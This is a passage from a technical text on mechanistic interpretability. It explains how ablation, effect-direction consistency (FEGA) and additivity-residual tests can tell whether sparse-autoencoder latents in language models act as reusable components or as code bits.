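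Raising one unit's activation far enough can also select another valid pattern in a code much larger than the sixteen shapes. Suppose every word has an arbitrary pattern of 64 active units, each with activation 1, and the later layers choose the word whose units have the highest total. The current word scores 64. Raising a unit outside its pattern by $\delta$ adds $\delta$ to the score of every word that uses that unit. If such a word shares $m$ units with the current one, it now scores $m + \delta$ and beats the current word once $\delta$ is greater than $64 - m$. The model then produces an ordinary word, and a reader can't tell from the text that the unit is only a code bit. The winner is whichever of these words shares the most units with the current one, so raising the unit will often produce the same word on similar prompts but not on very different ones.

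Two random patterns of 64 units out of 1,024 share four on average, so this usually takes an offset about 60 times the unit's normal activation, though related words may share many more units. An offset of 30 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the unit's normal activation. In a top-k layer, raising the unit before selection also pushes another unit out of the top k.

The safest approach is to start with a transplant, or with an offset no larger than the unit's normal activation, and then increase the strength in steps. If red appears in most contexts at normal strength and grows as the strength increases, that is evidence that the unit encodes a reusable component. If red appears only at many times the normal strength, the experimenter should first check whether random directions of the same size also produce it.

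## Comparing the direction of the unit's effect across contexts

An experimenter who measures the score for red is testing one guess about what a unit represents. To test the unit without a guess, the experimenter can remove it in many contexts, record the change in every output score, and check whether the resulting effect vectors point in the same direction. The vectors should be roughly parallel if the unit encodes a component. If it is a code bit and the readout comes after a nonlinear step, they should point in many directions.

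Comparing whole vectors also avoids one error from the steering tests, because if a unit always favours "Yes", its effect vectors point towards "Yes" whichever answer is intended.

### Why the same push can have different effects

Zeroing an SAE latent changes the model's activation by $-z_i d_i$, which has the same direction in every context. Later layers then transform that change. In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the *residual stream*. An early layer's contribution has a *direct effect* on the model's output through this sum, and an *indirect effect* through later layers that take the contribution as input and change their own outputs. Ablation measures both effects together.

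Even the direct effect can change direction, because the model normalises the final sum before converting it to logits. Let $r$ be that sum, $c$ the unit's contribution to it, $W_U$ the matrix that produces the logits and $y$ the original logits. If normalisation divides by $\sigma$ in the intact run and by $\sigma'$ after the removal, then, leaving out constant terms, the direct effect is

$$e = -\frac{1}{\sigma'}\, c\,W_U + \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right) y .$$

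The first term always points the same way, but the second scales up the logits the context already had, so its direction depends on the context. Suppose the unit contributes $(2, 0, 0)$, and the rest of the sum is $(0, 4, 0)$ in one context and $(0, 0, 4)$ in another. If normalisation divides by the vector's length, removing the unit changes the normalised vectors by $(-0.45, 0.11, 0)$ and $(-0.45, 0, 0.11)$. The cosine between these changes is 0.95. It falls to 0.85 if the unit contributes $(4, 0, 0)$, which is as large as the rest of the sum.

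A common shortcut keeps $\sigma$ fixed, which removes the second term. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared this shortcut with the exact direct effect for every attention head in GPT-2 Small. The average error was 49% of the average effect, and it fell to zero in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found that the change in scale offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The shortcut also cannot test consistency, because it turns the direct path into a linear readout, and every unit passes the test on a linear readout.

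Indirect effects can vary more because, although an attention head copies information from other tokens through a linear map, which tokens it reads depends on the context. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the usual calculation of direct effects between features is exact but ignores changes in attention patterns. If removing a unit makes a head read "car" instead of "apple", the effect vector depends on which words are in the prompt.

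The later MLP layers also respond differently in each context. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a formula for top-k latents that replace MLP layers. One latent's direct contribution to a later one is the earlier latent's activation times a fixed weight, provided that the later latent is among the top k. The set of later latents that respond changes with the context.

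The error in gradient estimates probably comes mainly from nonlinear steps other than normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* found that these estimates were no more accurate in a model without normalisation.

Direct and total effects can differ a lot. *The Hydra Effect* compared them for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter model on factual prompts. The two effects correlated poorly except in the late layers, and the direct effect was larger than the total for most prompts and layers. A consistency test should use total effects. Direct effects are useful afterwards for finding where effects that start out parallel begin to diverge.

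### Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis

Hoang and colleagues developed a fixed procedure for comparing effect vectors, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). For each latent, they take up to 64 contexts in which it is active. In each context $i$, they run the model on the SAE's reconstruction with and without the latent, which gives an effect vector $e_i$.

They then divide each effect vector by its length, $v_i = e_i / \lVert e_i \rVert$, so that only its direction counts, and average the cosines over all pairs of the $n$ contexts:

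$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne k} v_i \cdot v_k .$$

$C$ is 1 if all effects point the same way and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Suppose that removing a unit in three contexts changes the logits of "red", "green" and "blue" as follows:

| Context | red | green | blue | Length | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +3 | 0 | 5 | (−0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| 2 | −6 | +8 | 0 | 10 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
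| 3 | −4 | 0 | +3 | 5 | (−0.8, 0, 0.6) |

The cosines are 0.96 for contexts 1 and 2, 0.64 for 1 and 3, and 0.48 for 2 and 3, so $C = 0.69$. FEGA requires $C$ to be at least 0.80 for the effect to count as a single direction, so this unit would fail, even though removing it lowers "red" in every context. The vectors differ mainly in which colour replaces red, which may depend more on the context than on the unit.

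If the third vector had the opposite sign, $C$ would be −0.05, as low as it is for unrelated effects, even though the three vectors would still lie close to one line. FEGA therefore then checks for other patterns. The "spread" in the table is the total squared length of the $v_i$.

| Pattern | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| One ray | $C$ is at least 0.80 |
| One axis | One line holds at least 80% of the spread, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
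| Several directions | Two to four groups, each with at least 10% of the weight and a mean cosine of at least 0.70. Grouping raises the mean cosine by at least 0.10 and gives similar groups on subsets of the contexts |
| Low-dimensional span | 2, 3, 4 or 8 directions hold at least 90% of the spread, and the last of them holds more than a trivial share |
| Low-dimensional variation | After subtracting the average direction, at least 10% of the spread remains, and 2 to 4 directions hold at least 80% of it |

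FEGA labels a latent with the first pattern that fits. If the third vector in the example is reversed, the example just meets the thresholds for an axis, because one line holds 80.2% of the spread. However, FEGA only labels latents with at least eight usable contexts. If no pattern fits, weaker criteria may still give a label such as "diffuse", which means the effects are scattered over many directions. If those criteria fail too, FEGA labels the geometry "undefined".

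If the unit encodes a reusable component, its effects should form a ray, pointing in the same direction in every context. If they form an axis, the effect reverses in some contexts, which is evidence against a component. Effects in several directions could come from a code bit or from a unit with two meanings, but Hoang and colleagues warn that the groups of contexts may also match prompt templates or token positions.

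Dividing effects by their length hides differences in strength, so Hoang and colleagues separately flag latents whose effect sizes have a standard deviation larger than their mean. It also gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. If a unit has exactly the same effect in 57 of 64 contexts and effects in unrelated directions in the other seven, $C$ is about 0.79 and the unit fails. Some of those seven effects could be rounding errors, since FEGA discards only effects smaller than $10^{-12}$. A higher minimum, set from repeated runs or very weak control interventions, would exclude such errors.

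FEGA also compares logit changes without first subtracting the average change over all tokens, so a rise shared by every logit can make unrelated effects look parallel.

### Almost no latents with one direction

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to the language model Gemma-2-2B. They used three SAEs, each with 65,536 latents and trained on the residual stream after layer 12: a ReLU SAE, a TopK SAE and a Matryoshka Batch TopK SAE, which selects its active latents across a batch of inputs.

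They compared two kinds of latent. A *value-like* latent is tied to stable information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. A *pointer-like* latent supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as copying a word. They took the value-like latents from those that a mask selected for changing a city's country in RAVEL, the benchmark that transplants facts between cities.

The pointer-like latents came from four tasks in which the prompt supplies most of what the model needs:

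- repeating the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words
- giving the label that the prompt attaches to certain trigger words
- completing rules about invented categories, such as "every storpist is a stopin"
- translating single words in a format set by examples

For each task, Hoang and colleagues made 50,000 prompts that the model answers correctly, from 1,000 templates or sets of examples. They kept the latents that were active at the last token of at least 90% of the prompts overall, and of at least 90% of the prompts in at least nine out of ten sets.

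| Latents | Number | Ray | Axis or several directions | Low-dimensional | Diffuse | Undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 74 | 159 |
| Value-like, ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 12 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
| Value-like, TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 11 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Value-like, Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 3 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

The value-like rows include only latents with enough usable contexts. The 239 pointer-like cases include a latent once for each task in which it appears, and some latents appear in several tasks. In the TopK SAE, for example, the first two tasks share four of their ten latents.

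Rays make up 1.2% of the value-like latents in the TopK SAE and less than 0.4% in the other two. Structured effects that spread over several directions are much more common, at 14% to 36%. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing a latent for France may make "Japan" a more likely output in one prompt and shift the model towards Spanish in another.

However, these counts don't show that components are equally rare. Roughly half of the model's layers come after the SAE, and nobody has measured what $C$ would be for a known component at that depth. A latent that always lowers "France" can fail the ray test because of what replaces "France", like the unit in the three-colour example. More than half of the tested latents have undefined geometry, so FEGA gives no evidence about them.

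The contrast between the two groups is also uncertain, because Hoang and colleagues selected them in different ways. The pointer-like latents are active on nearly every prompt of a task, so some may respond to the format or to the fact that an answer comes next. A fairer comparison would also measure the geometry of other latents that are active just as often.

The earlier joint ablations show that the pointer-like latents do matter for the tasks. Hoang and colleagues removed each task's set of latents at the last token, this time keeping the SAE's error in place, and compared the effect with that of removing each of 20 control sets that were active about as often and as strongly. On the trigger-word task, removing nine TopK latents lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing the controls left it at 93.6% on average. The task's latents had a larger effect than the controls in all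 twelve combinations of task and SAE, but the effect was sometimes small. For example, removing five ReLU latents on the copying task lowered accuracy only to 95.7%, against 98.3% for the controls.

These ablations rule out the explanation that the selected latents do nothing as a group and the diffuse effects FEGA measured were only noise, but they don't show what any single latent contributes.

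The evidence comes from highly structured prompts and a single model, layer and SAE width. Hoang and colleagues add that logits combine the effects of every later layer, so a latent with diffuse effects on the output may still have a simple effect on nearby layers. They propose applying FEGA layer by layer to find where the effects become diffuse.

### A unit that copies whatever the prompt supplies

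We should expect diffuse effects from a component that performs an operation. Suppose a unit always copies a word from the prompt. Removing it makes "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another, so the effect vectors have little in common even though the unit does the same thing each time. This is the main way comparing directions can make a reusable component look like a code bit.

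The experimenter can avoid this by defining the output scores by each word's role in the prompt instead of by the word itself. In the example below, each prompt contains a word to copy and a distractor, which the model should not copy. The third word is absent from the prompt.

| Word to copy | Distractor | Change in "apple" | Change in "car" | Change in "river" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | car | −4 | +3 | 0 |
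| car | river | 0 | −4 | +3 |
| river | apple | +3 | 0 | −4 |

Every pair of effects has a cosine of −0.48 when compared word by word. If we instead list each effect's entries in the order "word to copy, distractor, absent word", all three effects are $(-4, +3, 0)$ and the mean cosine is 1.

But a readout defined relative to the right answer can also make code bits pass the test. Both errors occur with the sixteen coloured shapes. The table gives the mean cosine for three sets of detectors, over all objects that turn the unit on.

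| Unit removed | One detector per object | One detector per colour and per shape | The picture's own colour and own shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| red unit, code A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $b_1$, code B | 0 | 0.43 | 1 |
| $c_3$, code C | 0 | −0.04 | 0.77 |
| $c_4$, code C | 0 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

With object detectors, even the perfect red unit scores 0, because removing it switches off a different detector in each picture. Detectors for colours and shapes clearly separate the red unit from the code bits. With these detectors, $b_1$ gets an intermediate score because its effects fall into two groups, red to blue and green to yellow.

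The last column measures only whether the picture keeps its original colour and shape. Unit $c_3$ scores 0.77 in this column, just below FEGA's threshold for a ray, because removing the unit nearly always destroys the colour, the shape or both. Measuring only whether the right object is still there would be even worse, since every unit in the table would get a perfect score.

Accuracy and the logit of the right answer both have this weakness. Hoang and colleagues measure accuracy in their ablations, and *The Hydra Effect* measures the logit of each prompt's top token.

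The experimenter should therefore assign the roles according to the supposed operation rather than the correct answer. To test a supposed copying unit, the experimenter can write prompts where copying would produce the wrong word. Removing the unit should still make that word less likely if the unit copies, but should make the correct word less likely if the unit only supports correct answers.

A second check is to change only the word to be copied. If the unit encodes copying, its effect should shift to the new word. Another check is to transplant the unit's activation from a prompt about apples to one about cars. This should leave the answer as "car" if the unit encodes copying, but make "apple" more likely if it encodes apples.

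Neurons that regulate confidence are a real example of a constant function with changing targets. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* examined three such neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium. They have large output weights but push all logits by about the same amount, so they affect predictions mainly through normalisation, by changing the scale of everything else. Replacing each neuron's activation with its average made the original model's predictions worse but had no effect in the version without normalisation.

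For such a neuron, the first term in the direct-effect formula is nearly the same for every token, so subtracting the average change removes it. This leaves a multiple of the logits the context already had. The effect vector therefore points to different tokens in different contexts, but a given change in scale always multiplies the top answer's lead over the second by the same factor.

Some units may be even harder to name. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network can encode information by reference instead of by value. It might attach the same arbitrary label to two things that belong together, so a unit that forms part of the label would have no meaning in terms of inputs or outputs. The unit's effect might still be consistent when measured with a readout based on the relation, such as whether the model still pairs the right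 things.

They also explain how one concept could have several vectors with different effects. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's vector to the current one, giving $t_i + A t_{i-1}$. An SAE may then find one latent for "this word is toxic" and another for "the previous word was toxic". Both could be components, but removing one may change the next word differently from removing the other. This example is hypothetical, but it is a good reason not to pool the effects of latents with the same label.

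### Whether a part has to contribute the same thing everywhere

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn observed that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that both thoughts have the same parts, which works only if each part makes approximately the same contribution to both. They concluded that the mind can't be a connectionist network, because they thought such networks lack parts of this kind.

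Smolensky (1988), in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, replied that networks do have parts, but that the internal make-up of those parts depends on the context. Subtracting the features active for a cup without coffee from those active for a cup with coffee leaves hot liquid and a burnt smell, but also brown liquid touching porcelain. The same subtraction for a can or a tree would leave a different pattern. Smolensky says these patterns have a "family resemblance", and that what they share explains why coffee has similar consequences in each case.

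If two coffee patterns each had five equally active features and shared three, their cosine would be 0.6, too low to count as lying on a single ray. Smolensky would still count both as coffee. Anyone who sets a strict threshold on the cosine is therefore assuming an answer to the question the two sides were debating.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's account can accommodate a copying unit. They argue that "good" makes the same contribution in every context, roughly "meets the relevant interest in such things", and that the noun determines which interest is relevant. A good book is good to read, for example, while a good rest leaves you refreshed. By the same reasoning, a copying unit makes a constant contribution, "copy this word", even though the word it copies changes.

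The coffee case is harder because the part itself varies with context. Smolensky's account can still be tested. If the shared part of the coffee patterns produces the common consequences of coffee, subtracting only that part should remove those consequences in every context, and subtracting only the parts specific to cups or cans should leave them intact. The test would have to use whole patterns rather than single units, since Smolensky's parts are spread over many units and a single unit need not stand for anything as recognisable as coffee.

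## Testing whether the effects of co-active units add up

The tests so far change one unit, or one fixed group of units, and compare the effects across inputs. An additivity test uses a single input with several active units and checks whether removing units together has the same effect as the sum of removing each alone. The effects should add if the units encode components, but they may not if the units are bits of a codeword, because removing one bit may already destroy the codeword, so that removing a second has no further effect.

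### Two units

The *interaction* between two units compares four runs, as it did for the red-square detector. If $g$ is the readout, with everything outside the two units held fixed, the interaction is

$$g(\text{both}) - g(\text{first}) - g(\text{second}) + g(\text{neither}).$$

This equals the first unit's effect when the second is on, minus its effect when the second is off. For two units that raise the readout, the sign has a simple meaning:

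| Relation between the units | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They need each other | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| One can stand in for the other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The signs swap if both units lower the readout. If either of two units is enough to suppress "green", the score for green is 1 with neither unit on and 0 otherwise, so the interaction is +1 even though the units are interchangeable. The easiest approach is to choose a readout that both units raise.

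Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call these three relations ADDER, AND and OR gates. They looked for these gates among the connections between attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They then removed one or two connections into the same head or block. Removing one connection did little damage for OR gates. It did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, and much less than removing two for ADDER gates.

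AND gates usually connected heads with different functions, while OR gates almost always connected heads with the same function. A positive interaction therefore fits two different components that feed one detector, such as red and square. A negative interaction suggests that one unit is a duplicate or backup of the other, like the heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that take over when others fail.

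Chen and colleagues found the gates without testing every pair. They replaced each connection's signal in a normal run with its value from an altered prompt, then restored the normal signal in a run on the altered prompt. Breaking one input to an AND gate breaks the gate, but restoring one input doesn't repair it. For an OR gate, restoring one input repairs the gate, but breaking one input doesn't break it. A connection that matters in both experiments belongs to an ADDER gate. The same shortcut would work for units, but it depends on the threshold for "matters". If one experiment has a looser threshold than the other, additive connections are misclassified.

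Damage was measured with the KL divergence, which is a poor choice for calculating interactions. For small changes, it grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two units each shift the logits in the same way, removing both gives four times the divergence of removing one, instead of twice, so the units look like backups for each other even though their effects on the logits simply add up.

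### The additivity residual

With more than two units, the interaction between two of them can depend on the others. For example, a readout might be 1 only if at least two of three units are on, as in a code that stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If the third unit is on, either of the other two is enough, so their interaction is −1. If the third is off, both are needed, so their interaction is +1. An experimenter who tested the pair only in the intact network would measure only one of these two interactions.

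Sixteen active units have $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ subsets, too many to test on every prompt, so Ma and colleagues sample them. The toss of a fair coin decides whether each of a prompt's 16 most active latents belongs to the subset $S$ that they keep. They subtract the contributions $z_i d_i$ of the other latents from the model's activation and leave everything else in place, including the SAE's error. The readout is then $g(S)$. They fit a sum of separate effects,

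$$a(S) = \theta_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \theta_i ,$$

and measure how much of the variation in $g$ the best such sum leaves unexplained:

$$\mathrm{SAR}_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(g(S) - a(S))^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}[g(S)]} .$$

This is the *SAE Additivity Residual*. $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ is the same quantity when the fit also includes a term for each pair of latents, and $\mathrm{SAR}_r$ uses a fit with terms for groups of up to $r$ latents.

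Ma and colleagues prove that the residual consists entirely of interactions. For a group of units $B$, let $\Delta_B g$ be the group's interaction, which for a pair is the four-run formula above and for larger groups continues the same pattern of alternating signs. Let $p$ be the probability of keeping each unit. If the experimenter keeps or removes units independently, then

$$\mathrm{SAR}_r = \frac{\sum_{|B| > r} [p(1-p)]^{|B|} \, \big(\mathbb{E}[\Delta_B g]\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[g]} .$$

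The residual is the share of the readout's variance that comes from interactions among more than $r$ units, with each interaction averaged over the states of the units not involved in it. To prove this, we write $g$ as a sum with one term for each group of units, scaled so that the terms are uncorrelated. Their variances then add up to the variance of $g$, and the best fit of order $r$ keeps only the terms for groups of up to $r$ units.

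Some readouts are simple enough to calculate by hand. With $p = \tfrac12$:

| Readout | $\mathrm{SAR}_1$ | $\mathrm{SAR}_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Any weighted sum of the units, plus a constant | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if both of two units are on | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 if at least one of two units is on | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1 if exactly one of two units is on | 1 | 0 |
| 1 if at least two of three units are on | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 if all of four units are on | 11/15 | 1/3 |

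For the conjunction of two units, $g$ is 1 for one of the four subsets, so its variance is $\tfrac14 \cdot \tfrac34 = \tfrac{3}{16}$. The best sum gives each unit an effect of $\tfrac12$ and misses every value by $\tfrac14$, so the unexplained variance is $\tfrac1{16}$, a third of the total. For the conjunction of four units, there are 15 groups of one or more units, and each explains an equal share of the variance. The four single units explain 4/15, the six pairs 6/15, and the larger groups 5/15.

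The majority vote example comes from O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012). With the units and the output written as $\pm1$, the vote is $\tfrac12(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - x_1x_2x_3)$, which has no pair terms. The pair interactions of −1 and +1 average out, so fitting pair terms doesn't help.

A residual of 1/3 can mean that an effect requires both units or that either one is enough, because squaring removes the sign. Changing $p$ separates the two cases. If the experimenter keeps each unit with probability 3/4, the residual falls to 1/7 for "both" and rises to 3/5 for "at least one". Residuals are therefore comparable only between experiments with the same $p$, which should also use the same number of units. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the residual rose from 0.046 with 6 latents to 0.087 with 20.

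Random subsets rarely reveal long codewords. If each unit is kept with probability 0.5, a detector that needs all 16 units responds in only one subset in 65,536. An experimenter who samples a few hundred subsets will almost certainly miss that one, see no change in the readout and report a residual of zero. Keeping each unit with probability 0.9 instead leaves all 16 on in about 19% of subsets, so a sample of the same size would show the detector's response.

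### Small residuals in three language models

Ma and colleagues ran the main test on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B with six behaviours, such as making a verb agree with its subject, recalling a fact and choosing a pronoun, for a total of 18 settings with 1,000 prompts each. For each prompt, they sampled 384 subsets, fitted the effects on 256 of them and measured the residual on the other 128.

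The median residuals ranged from 0.015 to 0.082. Adding up the latents' separate effects therefore explained about 92% to 98% of the variation, even though removing half of the strongest latents is a large intervention. A readout that depended on one conjunction of two latents would have a residual of 0.33. So the latents that mattered most for these readouts had mostly additive effects.

Adding pair terms improved the predictions in all 18 settings. Average *rank fidelity*, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual order of the held-out subsets, rose from 0.978 to 0.996. The pairwise model has 137 coefficients instead of 17, so some of the improvement might come from the extra flexibility. To check this, Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 random terms for groups of three. The pairwise model did better than this alternative in every setting.

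The size of the pairwise residual is less certain, because with 137 coefficients fitted to 256 measurements, part of the held-out error comes from the fit itself. Increasing the number of fitting subsets from 224 to 256 hardly changed the rank fidelity but changed the pairwise residual by about 21%.

Low residuals are also easier to get near the output. These are the medians for copying a name, at the earliest and latest layers tested:

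| Model | Early layer | Residual | Late layer | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.298 | 10 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.137 | 5 | 0.0007 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 0.177 | 24 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8 | 0.200 | 27 | 0.256 |

Llama was the only one of the seven models in which the residual rose with depth. The
general fall could mean that later latents are more like components, or just that fewer nonlinear steps follow them. Even a code bit has additive effects if the rest of the network is nearly linear, so the residual of 0.0007 in the last layer of Pythia-70M is almost no evidence about its latents. A test that could distinguish these explanations would compare different units while keeping the later layers the same.

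### Rotated directions as a control

Ma and colleagues made this comparison by mixing the 16 contributions on each prompt into 16 new ones. If the columns of $D$ are the original contributions, the new ones are the columns of $DQ$, where $Q$ is a random rotation that leaves their total unchanged. For three contributions, one such rotation gives

$$\tfrac23\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 - \tfrac13\delta_3, \qquad -\tfrac13\delta_1 + \tfrac23\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3, \qquad \tfrac23\delta_1 - \tfrac13\delta_2 + \tfrac23\delta_3 .$$

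The three new contributions still add up to $\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$, but each includes some of every part, so none corresponds to a single part.

Suppose a later layer counts how many of the three parts have a strength above one half. With the original contributions, each one kept adds 1 to the count, so the residual is 0. With the mixtures, keeping one gives two parts a strength of $\tfrac23$, so the count is 2. Keeping two gives strengths of $\tfrac43$, $\tfrac13$ and $\tfrac13$, so the count is 1. Keeping all three gives a count of 3. The best sum of separate effects now leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained, although the later layer hasn't changed.

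If a layer has reusable parts that later computation handles separately, directions that match the parts should therefore have lower residuals than mixtures of them. If the SAE's latents were themselves arbitrary mixtures, mixing them again should make no systematic difference. The rotated version is a well-matched control because, with $p = \tfrac12$, the activations the model receives have the same mean and covariance before and after the rotation, so the rotation doesn't disturb the model more on average.

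The latents had lower median residuals than the rotated directions in all 18 settings, based on 100 prompts per setting and eight rotations per prompt. The gap varied a lot:

| Setting | SAE latents | Rotated directions | Prompts where the latents beat the median rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, subject–verb agreement | 0.0218 | 0.1196 | 100% |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 0.0630 | 0.1776 | 100% |
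| Llama, choosing a pronoun | 0.1089 | 0.1488 | 87% |
| Gemma, Mary-and-John task | 0.0213 | 0.0240 | 66% |
| Mistral, comparing numbers | 0.0646 | 0.0656 | 54% |

The latents also had smaller residuals than the rotated directions in all 33 comparisons at different depths. But the rotated directions' residual fell too, in eight of nine comparisons between early and late layers. So the shorter path from late layers to the output explains part of the decrease with depth, and the choice of directions explains the remaining gap within each layer.

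This is good evidence that the latents, taken together, suit the later layers better than random mixtures do. It is much weaker evidence that any one latent is a component unit, because rotated directions differ from sparse code bits in other ways. A code bit has one fixed output direction and is on for many inputs, whereas a rotated direction never recurs because Ma and colleagues drew new rotations for every prompt. The network may also have learned to use its own code bits, while the mixtures produce combinations like $\tfrac43$ of one latent and $-\tfrac13$ of another. Some of the extra interaction may therefore come from later layers receiving states they never learned to handle.

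The gap between code bits and rotated directions could also partly reflect a few dominant latents instead of many reusable ones. A unit that is either kept or removed has only two states, and a straight line fits any two values. If a single latent determines the readout, its residual is therefore 0 however nonlinear the later layers are. Rotation spreads that latent over 16 directions, and the nonlinearity then appears as interactions between them. Reporting how much of the variance each latent's separate effect explains would help distinguish the two explanations.

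Random rotations can't show that the SAE found the best directions either. If green is a pair of units, as in the mixed code, some other set of directions might have an even lower residual. A good reconstruction doesn't rule this out. In a comparison of six SAEs on one layer of Gemma-3 1B, prompts with larger additivity residuals had more wrong predictions about whether a subset would raise or lower the readout, but prompts with larger reconstruction errors did not.

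### Combining steering directions

Additivity is harder to achieve when experimenters add directions than when they remove active latents. Ma and colleagues tested combinations of 16 latents that earlier work had selected for steering Llama-3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Each latent was in a different layer and had a published steering strength. They measured accuracy for 1,024 combinations on 1,400 questions from 14 subjects.

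Separate effects predicted the results poorly. The residual was 0.642, and rank fidelity on held-out combinations was 0.5874. Adding pair effects lowered the residual to 0.389 and raised rank fidelity to 0.7790. Rank fidelity rose from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry, but it fell from 0.51 to 0.42 in law and slightly in three other subjects.

A residual of 0.642 isn't enough to conclude that these latents are code bits. Accuracy changes in jumps, so effects that add up in the logits still interact when measured by accuracy. The directions are also added at different layers, so an earlier one changes the activations that a later one is added to. Part of the residual is also estimation error. The same 16 directions had a residual of 0.777 with 384 combinations instead of 1,024.

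Steering vectors for personality or style have a similar problem. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that combining more vectors weakened the intended traits, and that with four traits most methods had no effect or the opposite of the intended effect. *ORBIT* (2026) attributes some of this instability to overlap between vectors. The vectors for "concise" and "expert" have a cosine of −0.45, so adding them partly cancels both, while those for "casual" and "empathetic" have a cosine of 0.46 and reinforce each other.

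With a linear readout, the joint effect of two opposing vectors is still the sum of their separate effects, even if that sum is close to zero, so this kind of overlap is not an interaction. To find out whether units interact, the experimenter has to compare their joint effect with the sum of their separate effects on the same readout, including each vector's unwanted effect on the other trait.

Interactions can also arise in the dictionary itself. An ordinary SAE sums its latents' separate contributions, whereas *PolySAE* (2026) also includes terms for combinations of latents. Removing one latent then also removes its contribution to those terms, so effects may not add up even with a linear readout. For 21 of 27 concepts, steering GPT-2 with PolySAE directions moved the text closer to the combined concept than steering with ordinary SAE directions did. Some combined concepts may therefore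 need their own direction.

### Interactions that come from the scale

Units' effects on probabilities interact even if their effects on the logits add perfectly. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) traces this to the denominator of the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Every probability depends on all the logits, so the effect of one piece of evidence depends on the others. In the table below, each of two units always adds 2 to the log-odds of the right answer.

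| Log-odds with neither unit | Probability: neither | One unit | Both | Interaction in probability | Interaction in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 | −0.46 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 | −0.87 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 | −0.46 |

Using probabilities to measure effects makes the same two units seem to depend on each other in one context and to substitute for each other in another. Log-probabilities give a negative interaction every time. A language model's usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative log-probability of the right token, so an experimenter who measures damage by the rise in loss would tend to mistake additive units for backups.

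Like sign reversals, the direction of the interactions can help rule out a change of scale. *The geometry of G × E*, a paper on genes and environments, proves that if two effects add on some scale, an increasing convex transformation can create interactions in only one direction relative to the main effects, so finding both directions rules out such a transformation. This test doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the table, because the curve from log-odds to probability is convex below 0.5 and concave above it.

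Sailer and Harms (2017) suggest a practical remedy in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*. They estimated the scale on which the effects of mutations come closest to adding up, and converted the data to that scale before looking for interactions. Five of seven datasets had a nonlinear scale, but significant interactions among several mutations remained in all seven.

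For a language model, the first step is to measure the readout as a logit difference. If the residual is still large, the experimenter can fit a smooth increasing curve that relates the sum of the unit effects to the readout, then measure what the curve leaves unexplained. A conjunction with outputs of exactly 0, 0, 0 and 1 still leaves a residual after this correction, because no change of scale can make three equal values unequal. But a softer conjunction with outputs of 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1 becomes perfectly additive after taking logarithms. Both residuals are worth reporting, because comparing them shows how much of the original residual a change of scale could explain.

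### Latents that cancel each other

Some interactions come from how the SAE divides up the model's activations. In the middle layers of many language models, a few very large activations make one direction account for most of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that a top-k SAE can reconstruct this direction from several latents that each point mostly in other directions, as long as their components in those directions cancel.

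Suppose the activation is $a v$, where $v$ has length 1, and the SAE reconstructs it from the two directions $\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u$ and $\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$. With both latents present, the parts along $u$ cancel. If $\cos\theta = \tfrac14$, removing either latent gives a squared error of $4a^2$, so adding the separate effects predicts $8a^2$ for removing both, but the actual error is only $a^2$. The latents seem to depend strongly on each other, but most of the damage from removing one comes from breaking the cancellation and has little to do with what the pair represents.

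These latents behave like bits in a code created by SAE training. Independent training runs build the same direction from different sets of latents, and on average 47 of the 50 most important latents in one run had no match in another.

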